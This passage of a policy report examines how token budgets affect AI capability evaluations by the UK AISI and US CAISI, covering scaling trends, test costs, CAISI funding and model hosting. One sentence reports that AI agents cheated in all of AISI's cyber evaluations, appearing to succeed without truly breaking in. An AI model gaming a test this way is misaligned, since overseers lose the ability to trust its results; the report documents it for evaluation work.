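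Each model made ten attempts at every task on the public benchmarks. It could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the attempts the software told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. McFadyen and colleagues then compared the score at the largest budget that testers normally use with the score at their own, larger limit:

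| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
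| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look negligible because some testers already use large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which presented the research to a wider audience in July, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Most of that gain comes before the budget reaches the upper end of the usual range. A tester who already allows 7 million tokens on TerminalBench would therefore gain little from allowing 10 million, while one who stops at 1 million would gain much more.

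Hacking scores were still rising at the budget limit for all ten models on the short tasks and for three of five on The Last Ones. One of the two exceptions was the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, whose score levelled off before 100 million tokens, while the earlier checkpoint's score was still rising at that point. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if the last doubling of the budget adds less than about 0.3 percentage points. The newer checkpoint probably had less room to improve, since an attempt that completes all 32 steps cannot score any higher.

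Two features of the study affect how far its numbers apply elsewhere. The gain on FrontierMath was measured on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The main results also count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks but did not change the conclusions about budgets.

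Readers of published scores often cannot tell which budget produced them. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 published descriptions of tests on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### A steeper trend and a power law

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI measures progress with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For years it allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, and in February 2026 it estimated that, with this budget, the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

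In July, AISI tested models from the past year with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. It found that the trend in estimated horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller. For the best models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

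The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In May the longest task in AISI's collection took a human 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon would be an extrapolation. AISI wrote that month that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap, because the newest models succeeded at almost everything. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

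Longer tasks need more tokens, which explains why a fixed budget holds back newer models most. AISI took the cheapest successful run by any model on each of 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then compared the number of tokens with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

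A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if b is 1, and about five times as many if b is 0.7. The Last Ones fits this pattern reasonably well. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each of the 20 hours it takes a person. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. Those steps are bigger than the fitted exponent implies, so the rule is only a rough guide.

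Human time is also a poor predictor of how many tokens an agent will use on a particular task, so testers cannot rely on it to set that task's budget. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software tasks and found only a modest correlation between human difficulty ratings and the tokens agents used. Nearly 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Accuracy also stopped rising in the more expensive runs. These findings don't contradict AISI's result, which covers a far wider range of task lengths and counts only the cheapest success.

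### Why checking matters

HealthBench was the clearest exception to the pattern. All six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work.

An agent writing a program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. An agent attacking a server can check whether it has succeeded by trying to read the protected file. Both can use the feedback from each failed attempt and keep trying until one works. A model giving medical advice gets no such feedback. HealthBench grades its answer against a list of points that doctors wrote. The model never sees the list, and thinking for longer does not reveal it.

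Humanity's Last Exam shows the effect of feedback more directly, because McFadyen and colleagues ran the same questions with and without it. The larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it did not. On a pass-or-fail version of HealthBench's grading, repeated answers raised the score by about 14 points, but only because the study kept the best answer, which a patient would have no way of identifying.

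For government testers, this means the most expensive tests are in the fields with the best feedback. One is hacking, where AISI has also measured the largest dangerous capabilities. Real attackers get the same kind of feedback as the tests provide, since they can see whether a break-in has worked. Many questions about biological weapons are more like HealthBench, because properly checking an answer takes a laboratory experiment. A modest token budget may be enough for those questions.

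### What one evaluation costs

AISI's collection of short hacking tasks, 78 in the July analysis, gives a realistic size for a worked example. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each task, every attempt uses 100 million tokens, and the price is $5 per million tokens:

78 tasks × 10 attempts × 100 million tokens = 78 billion tokens

78,000 million tokens × $5 per million = $390,000

That cost covers one version of one model. Real prices depend on the kind of token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's best generally available model at $8 per million input tokens (the text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens (the text it writes). If 1% of the tokens are output, an attempt costs $832 and the whole evaluation costs about $649,000.

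Caching reduces this sharply. The developer's server keeps its processed form of the text that the model has already read, so it does not have to process the same text again at the next step, and Anthropic charges $0.20 per million for cached tokens. Suppose 95% of the tokens are cached, 4% are new input and 1% are output, which is plausible given how little new text each step adds. An attempt then costs:

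(95 × $0.20) + (4 × $8) + (1 × $40) = $91

The evaluation comes to about $71,000. The prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models* lead to higher totals for the same mix:

| Price used | One attempt | All 780 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $5 per million tokens | $500 | $390,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | $832 | $649,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 95% cached | $91 | $71,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no caching | $1,040 | $811,000 |
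| GPT-6 Astra, 95% cached | $185 | $144,000 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, 95% cached | $370 | $289,000 |

These totals leave out the small surcharge for storing text in the cache. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, may be the most relevant comparison for hacking tests. Fable 5.2's safeguards pass many hacking requests to a weaker model, so an ordinary customer could not use Fable 5.2 for these tests.

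Early stopping saves more because most attempts do not need the full budget. An attempt can end as soon as the agent succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues also ended an attempt when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On four of the five benchmarks, more than 90% of attempts ended this way when the models received no feedback. AISI's optstop tool applies a similar idea to the whole test, running more attempts where the result is still uncertain and stopping where it is stable.

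In AISI's March experiment, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At $10 each, 780 attempts would cost $7,800. McFadyen and colleagues list about $80 per run for The Last Ones, close to the $91 in the example. Those tests used older models, and current ones may cost more.

A tester can also save the large budget for the tasks that need it. AISI does this, allowing 2.5 million tokens on its easier tasks and 50 million on the harder ones. If a model reliably solved 58 of the 78 tasks within 2.5 million tokens, only the other 20 would need 100 million. At the flat $5 price, the bill would then fall from $390,000 to about $107,000.

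Besides paying for tokens, the tester has to run the simulated network and examine what the agent did. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so when an agent is scored as succeeding at 80 million tokens, a human may need to confirm that it actually broke in.

### Who pays for AISI's tokens

AISI publishes the cost of its runs but not who pays for them. It may buy access, or developers may give it free access, particularly before release, when a model may have no public price. Free access would not be unusual, since OpenAI and Anthropic have promised model credits to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab.

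AISI can afford to pay for this kind of testing, but thirty evaluations a year at $390,000 each would cost $11.7 million, about a seventh of its £66 million budget. Caching and early stopping would make that share far smaller. If developers pay, AISI spends almost nothing, but the size of its tests depends on how many tokens each company is willing to supply.

### Would an attacker spend as much?

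Testing at 100 million tokens makes less sense if no attacker would pay for them. Bowley makes this argument about the Mythos Preview result in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (A pen tester, or penetration tester, breaks into a client's systems to find weaknesses.) Bowley calculates that a human expert would do the same job more cheaply, quickly and reliably.

Whether the human is cheaper depends largely on how one prices the tokens. If every token cost as much as an output token, at $30 to $50 per million, a 100-million-token attempt would cost $3,000 to $5,000. With three successes in ten attempts, each completed attack would cost $10,000 to $17,000. Twenty hours of an expert's time at an assumed $150 an hour would cost $3,000, so Bowley would be right. At $91 an attempt, the figure in the caching example, a completed attack would cost about $300, a tenth of what the expert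 costs. The $91 figure is more realistic because nearly all the tokens in a long run are repeated input, and attackers get the same caching discount as everyone else.

The cost is also falling. Anthropic cut its prices by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models need fewer tokens for hacking tasks they can already solve. An attacker can also run an open-weight model on rented chips, without a developer's safeguards. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in hacking, although AISI cautions that they may take longer to match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

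A better reason for doubt is that AISI's test networks are easier to attack than real ones. They have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm doesn't count against the agent. If an attacker made ten attempts on a real company, the first failure might alert the security team and ruin the rest. A criminal can get around this by attacking many companies at once, but only if he doesn't mind which one he robs.

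Tests with small budgets are still useful because they show what a person with little money could do. Tests with large budgets show what a government or a criminal group could do, and what may become cheap within a year or two. AISI therefore reports results across a range of budgets, and keeps its 2.5-million-token limit so it can compare new models with old ones.

### Predicting the expensive result

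AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from runs with smaller token budgets. The simplest method uses the logarithmic pattern from March. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks at 5 million tokens and 46% at 10 million, a gain of 6 points per doubling. A budget of 100 million is another 3.3 doublings, so the tester would forecast 46 + (3.3 × 6), or about 66%, using a tenth of the tokens.

This forecast is too high if returns diminish at larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems improved throughout this range, but at the largest budgets each tenfold increase helped less than earlier ones had. At that point, extending a single attempt improved results no faster than repeated independent attempts would have.

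A forecast can also be too low. No model completed The Last Ones before 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million and looked only at completed attacks would have had only zeros and no trend to extend. Counting steps helps here. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to get a signal, called hinting, in which the tester reveals part of the solution, measures how the score rises with the size of the hint, and works back to the score with no hint. On mathematics and exam questions, hinting cut the median error in predicting a larger model's score from 21 percentage points to 4.3. These predictions were across model sizes, however, and nobody has yet shown that hinting works across token budgets.

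Individual runs are very hard to predict. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave forecasters, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the first 5 to 20% of an AI research agent's run. None did better than assuming the score would stay where it was, because agents tend to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. The models got better at ranking tasks by how much room for improvement was left when they had several runs of each task, and eight runs worked better than two.

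Runs with small token budgets can therefore help AISI decide which tasks to test with the large budget, but they cannot yet replace large-budget runs. AISI is also working on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more tokens no longer let a model complete additional tasks. Finding that point for a new model still requires some runs that go past it.

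## The US centre's budget and its search for servers

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, compared with AISI's £66 million (about $86 million) a year. CAISI ran its published tests of open-weight models on rented cloud chips, and there is no sign that it has anything like AISI's reserved share of a public supercomputer.

### Where the $15 million comes from

About $10 million of it came from the funding act for the Commerce Department and several other agencies, which President Trump signed on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). In a statement attached to the act, quoted by the budget tracker Federal Budget IQ, lawmakers directed at least $55 million to AI research at NIST and "up to" $10 million of that to CAISI, so NIST could have given the centre less.

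The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government, supplied the rest. It lent CAISI $10 million to spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that the loan predates the centre's renaming as CAISI and has a narrower purpose than the centre's current duties. The loan does cover building evaluation tools and testing models and their safeguards.

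The two years the loan covered are over. Unless CAISI saved some of the money, it needs a larger appropriation in fiscal 2027 just to avoid a cut of about a third.

The White House has asked for a larger budget for CAISI. IFP puts the request at $27 million, an $11 million base plus $16 million for expansion. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST's budget and planning directors, show CAISI's budget growing from $11 million to $28 million. The difference may just be rounding. The extra money would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, studying the leading Chinese models, and tracking AI progress in general.

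The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million. CAISI would more than double in size while NIST shrank, which could make it harder for the agency's leaders to find it more money. IFP suggests that NIST's leaders could move money to CAISI from other laboratory work without waiting for Congress. That would take money from colleagues who already face cuts, and lawmakers who wrote "up to" $10 million might object.

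### What Congress has done

On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, less than the White House requested. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer reports that he also withdrew it because a House rule stops such bills from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which was then $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Brian Babin,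 who chairs the House Science Committee, promised to work on the funding level before the bill goes further.

Congress had not finished the year's funding bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October. According to a headline on the House Appropriations Committee's website, the House had sent the president a bill to avert an October shutdown. Such stopgap bills normally continue spending at the previous year's rate, so CAISI probably started the year on its old appropriation and without the loan.

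The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills on 12 November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* names AI among the research fields the committee wants to support at NIST and two other science agencies. House appropriators gave NIST's laboratories $725 million in their own draft, slightly less than the White House requested. The two chambers must agree on a single bill before CAISI can get a larger budget.

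| Source or proposal | Amount for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | up to $10 million | In law since January 2026 |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | about $5 million a year | Covered fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | Awaiting Congress |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million a year | Approved in committee in June 2026 |
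| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |

### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP estimated the cost of each duty that the Trump administration has given CAISI and arrived at two budgets. A "limited" centre, at $26 million a year, could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. An "equipped" centre, at $84 million, could carry out all of the duties, including more frequent testing and joint work with the intelligence agencies. The White House's request is close to the limited budget and predates the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models whose hacking ability prompted IFP's report.

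Most of the money is for staff. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary. On that assumption, CAISI's $15 million would support roughly 33 people. This is consistent with Transformer's report that AISI has more than three times as many staff.

IFP wants CAISI to have more money, so it has some reason to prefer a high figure. But it consulted leading testing organisations and compared its staffing levels with AISI's. Its $84 million target is not extravagant, since it is slightly less than AISI's budget.

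IFP sets the compute budget as a percentage of other costs. It adds up staff and overheads, then adds 10% of that base for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. The total is therefore 118% of the base:

base = $84 million ÷ 1.18 = $71.2 million

compute = $71.2 million × 0.08 = $5.7 million

IFP's breakdown by type of work provides a check on the compute estimate. Its four main categories come to $52 million. IFP recommends one support employee for every six to ten technical staff. If the $52 million is all for technical staff, adding support staff at that ratio and then 10% for overheads gives a base of $63 million to $67 million. Compute would then cost $5.0 million to $5.3 million, and the whole centre $74 million to $79 million. That total is a little below IFP's figure of "up to" $84 million, but the compute estimate hardly changes.

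### What 8 percent would buy

At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed in earlier sections, $5.7 million would rent 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about 4% of what Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. The table applies IFP's proportions to three budgets. Its last column uses the $71,000 hacking evaluation from the previous section, which consists of 780 attempts of 100 million tokens each.

| Total budget | Compute budget | GPU-hours at $3 | Chips running all year | Or: hacking evaluations at $71,000 |
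|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million (fiscal 2026) | $1.0 million | 340,000 | 39 | 14 |
| $26 million (limited) | $1.8 million | 590,000 | 67 | 25 |
| $84 million (equipped) | $5.7 million | 1.9 million | 217 | 80 |

The top row is what CAISI would spend if it followed IFP's formula, and its actual spending on compute may be quite different.

Only a few developers release frontier models, but evaluating a model usually takes more than one run. IFP points out that testers have to experiment with the software around a model to get its best performance. If CAISI tried five set-ups at full scale for each model, 80 large evaluations a year would cover 16 models, and the $1.0 million in the top row would cover fewer than three.

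Longer tasks would use up the money even faster. AISI's rule of thumb is that a week's work takes an agent billions of tokens. At one billion tokens per attempt, the same evaluation would cost about $710,000, and even the equipped centre could afford only eight a year. Falling prices and free access from developers, with whom CAISI has testing agreements, would help.

IFP's equipped centre would have about 185 employees, so its $5.7 million compute budget comes to about $31,000 each, enough to run slightly more than one chip per person all year. Training one 70-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost $1.2 million, a fifth of that budget. Spending 8% on compute is therefore plausible for a body that mostly tests finished models, but too low for one that also trains its own for independent research. IFP's list of duties is mostly testing, standards and analysis, so 8% suits the centre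 it describes.

### The notice to hosting companies

Early in 2026 NIST published a notice asking which companies could host open-weight models for CAISI and run them on request. Hansen, writing in the trade publication MeriTalk, describes it as a way to gauge what companies could offer. Such a notice doesn't commit the government to buying anything. Companies had until 10 March to reply.

NIST wanted a supplier that could set up newly released models quickly, run them accurately, expand capacity at short notice and stay reliable. It also wanted a supplier that would not keep the data that passed through the models.

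Fast set-up matters because anyone, including criminals, can use an open-weight model as soon as its developer publishes it, and CAISI cannot ask for a few weeks to test it first. Loading a new model usually takes more than copying files. New designs often need changes to the software that runs them, and someone has to find out why the first attempt crashes or produces nonsense.

A badly configured model still answers questions, but less well, so a tester who didn't notice the problem would report that the model was weaker than it is. To guard against this, CAISI repeats a test whose result the developer has published and checks that its own score matches. Small details can affect scores. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that the developer supplies.

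CAISI works in bursts, so a supplier that can expand quickly suits it. The centre may need dozens of chips for two weeks after an important release and few the week after that. An institute that owned enough chips for its busiest week would leave most of them idle for much of the year.

The condition on data protects the tests. CAISI has written private benchmarks, including one made up of sensitive biological questions, and a copy left on a supplier's servers could leak. Leaked questions can also end up in a new model's training data, which may inflate its score. Max Fenkell, head of policy at CAISI's partner Scale AI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn widely distributed ones.

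NIST expected to ask for price quotations by the end of March and possibly to award a contract by the end of June. CAISI's later reports don't show whether it did, because they give the types of chip but not the supplier. In the July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI wrote that it had put the model on its "own cloud-based servers" and had not used outside companies' services to run it. CAISI may have rented plain servers and done the work itself, or a contractor may have set up machines for its exclusive use.

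### Why CAISI avoids Chinese developers' services

CAISI could avoid this problem by paying Z.ai or DeepSeek, which both sell access to their models over the internet at low prices, to run the models. DeepSeek's listed prices for V4 Pro, its most capable model in early 2026, are $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. With the mix of tokens assumed in the previous section, an attempt of 100 million tokens would cost about $12 and all 780 attempts about $9,200.

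CAISI says it does not use these services because they may give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards. A developer can filter the questions and answers that pass through its own service, or change the model without telling anyone. People who download an open-weight model and run it themselves do not get those filters. A serious attacker would use this unfiltered version, so CAISI needs to test it.

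Confidentiality is probably just as important. If CAISI used a Chinese company's servers, the company would see CAISI's private benchmarks and could train its next model on the questions. It would also get a good idea of which dangers the American government was worried about.

Testers who don't control the servers may have to limit their tests, as seems to have happened with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July, without waiting for the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". It doesn't describe the setup, but without published weights they were probably relying on machines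 that somebody else ran.

They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from one public benchmark of 41 tasks, so this estimate was less certain than those for other models. They also ran it on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The partial test was still useful because it showed within a week that a model about to become freely available could sometimes break into a weakly defended network by itself.

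### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

Running an open-weight model takes enough chips to hold its weights, however few questions the tester wants to ask. Take a model with a trillion parameters, compressed to one byte each:

10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

On a machine built like Isambard-AI, whose four-chip nodes have 384 GB of memory each, the 1,000 GB of weights would need three nodes, or twelve chips. Three nodes have 1,152 GB, which would leave 152 GB free.

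That space must hold the working data for every conversation, and how much each one needs depends on the model's design. At an assumed 70 kilobytes per token, which is realistic for designs that compress this data, an agent with 100,000 tokens of context needs 7 GB. The 152 GB of free space is enough for 21 such agents at once, or somewhat fewer after other software uses some of it.

A fourth node would add 384 GB. None of it has to hold weights, so there would be room for 76 agents instead of 21. Suppose each of the 780 attempts takes ten hours and agents run at the same speed in both cases, which is slightly optimistic for the larger group:

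| Nodes | Chips | Agents at once | Time for 780 attempts | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 21 | 380 hours (16 days) | 4,560 | $13,700 |
| 4 | 16 | 76 | 110 hours (5 days) | 1,760 | $5,300 |

With a third more chips, the test would finish in less than a third of the time and cost less than half as much. A tester that can rent only the minimum number of chips therefore pays more per attempt and waits longer. Both totals are in the same range as the $9,200 DeepSeek would charge for a test of this size, so CAISI doesn't pay much extra to run models itself, provided it keeps the chips busy.

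GLM-5.2 illustrates the memory problem. It has 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). At one byte each, the weights would fit in two 384 GB nodes but leave only 15 GB for conversations, so in practice the model would need three. CAISI used larger chips, including Nvidia's H200, which has 141 GB of memory. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, enough to hold GLM-5.2 with 375 GB free.

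CAISI chose the one-byte version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. The uncompressed version would have taken twice the memory. Compression can make a model less accurate, so CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and found that the model's scores had not dropped significantly.

These costs are small even for CAISI. It completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model (CAISI, 2026). Renting 16 chips for those 22 days would cost about $25,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, while employing one technical worker for a year costs fourteen times as much. For tests of open-weight models, CAISI is therefore likely to run short of engineers before it runs short of money for chips. A good hosting company would save it some engineering work, which may be the main benefit of the arrangement NIST was looking for.

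### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on rented H200 and B200 chips, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, on nine benchmarks in five subjects (CAISI, 2026). Two of the nine use non-public questions: part of ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software in another programming language.

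| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
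| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between them:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the scores that best match all the known results, which for this report came from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI then converts the models' abilities to a scale on which a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek gives it roughly 13 times the odds of solving the same task.

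CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed about as well as GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The two assessments differ largely because they used different tests. The models are close together on well-known science and mathematics benchmarks, where most scores are above 90% and there is little room for a large gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro is far behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking tasks, none of which were in DeepSeek's report.

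Readers could suspect CAISI of choosing tests that favour American models, since it belongs to the Commerce Department and Gates and Szakal list America's "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors" among the aims of its expansion. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reported a result that favoured DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs.

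The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the hacking benchmark's 285 tasks and used the statistical model to estimate its score on the full set. In AISI's hacking tests, the best Chinese open-weight models, including V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind closed models.

The token budget may also have held scores down. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens for each hacking task and each PortBench task. It counts output tokens in full, adds 23% of the new input, and then adds 2% of all input, including text that the model rereads:

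weighted tokens = output + (0.23 × new input) + (0.02 × total input)

An attempt that uses 100 million ordinary tokens, including 1 million of output and 4 million of new input, comes to 1 + 0.92 + 1.98 = 3.9 million weighted tokens. At that ratio, CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens equals about 26 million ordinary tokens. That is about ten times AISI's old limit of 2.5 million but about half the 50 million that AISI now uses for harder tasks. In AISI's experiments, recent models kept improving with extra tokens well beyond 26 million. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, where its limit was half as large, tend to be lower than other testers', and lists the token budget as a likely cause.

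CAISI applied the same weighted budget to every model, which makes the comparison fair in one sense. But newer and stronger models gain the most from extra tokens, so a larger budget might have raised every model's score and also widened the gap between DeepSeek and stronger models.

### Other agencies' machines

The Department of Energy runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and already works with AI companies on them. Its staff have the security clearances and weapons expertise that CAISI needs for nuclear and chemical tests. IFP expects CAISI to develop such tests jointly with Energy or the Department of Homeland Security. The Economy Act lets federal agencies buy services from one another. IFP suggests that other agencies could use it to pay CAISI for evaluations, and CAISI could presumably use it to pay Energy for computer time.

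CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 mention only cloud chips, so it did not need the Department of Energy's machines for those tests. Those machines would be more useful for secret work, such as tests whose questions contain weapons information. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the department, partly because of its computing resources. The House bill would order a study of moving the centre from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department.

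In August, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's main AI programme, which applies AI and the department's supercomputers to scientific research (NIST, 2026). It joined through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, which are separate from CAISI, so the arrangement doesn't obviously give CAISI any computer time.

The National AI Research Resource is the nearest American equivalent of Britain's AIRR. It began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June for a bill to make it permanent. Obernolte, who also wrote this bill, says its purpose is to keep advanced AI research going in universities. In September the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, set up a centre to widen access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The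 National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). CAISI would be an odd applicant to the resource, and a system shared with students would not suit its private tests. CAISI could still gain indirectly if university teams used the resource for safety research that it can't afford.

CAISI's most useful partner may be the UK's AISI. In their joint test of Kimi K3, CAISI had access to AISI's simulated network and a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, several times the limit it set for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two institutes don't say which of them paid for the test.

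### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

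Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials (Budd 2026). He argued that CAISI's published work helps American researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, and asked the administration to let CAISI and the NSA work together. CAISI's reports mostly give scores and methods, which are of little use to a hacker, though it is reasonable to worry that a detailed report on what a model can attack could help an attacker choose tools.

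The halt was short, at least for Chinese models. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, about five weeks after the news of the halt. NIST's news list for the centre also includes the Kimi K3 results and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. All the model assessments listed since June concern Chinese models and include American models only for comparison.

CAISI's role is now narrower than its name suggests. The executive order gave classified cyber testing to other agencies. Transformer reports that CAISI had little influence when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on their technical capabilities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Fall took over after his predecessor lost the job within four days. CAISI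 still tests models and drafts guidance, recently on handling security incidents and on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

If the NSA does the classified tests on its own computers, CAISI may need less compute than IFP assumed. The government's most important measurements would then happen on machines whose size and cost are secret. Even CAISI's public reports, which list chip types and token limits, leave out how many chips it rented, for how long and at what price.

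## Testing unreleased models on the developer's own servers

CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on rented chips because anyone can download those models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private, so for AISI to test one of these models before release, the model has to run on chips the developer controls. Even with all of Isambard-AI, AISI could not run the model itself, because it has no copy of the weights.

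Developers have good reasons to keep the weights to themselves. Someone with a copy could remove the safeguards or sell the model to a competitor, and the developer could never get the copy back. A few cloud companies also run closed models for their customers, but only with the developer's permission.

### How a remote test works

The tester's own computers still run the testing software. This kind of software repeatedly sends text over the internet to the model on the developer's servers, then carries out the commands in the model's replies on the tester's own simulated network. AISI built a free program of this kind, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

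The tester chooses the tasks and scores the results, using ordinary servers that it owns or rents. The developer decides which version of the model answers and how fast, and can record everything the tester sends.

### The agreements

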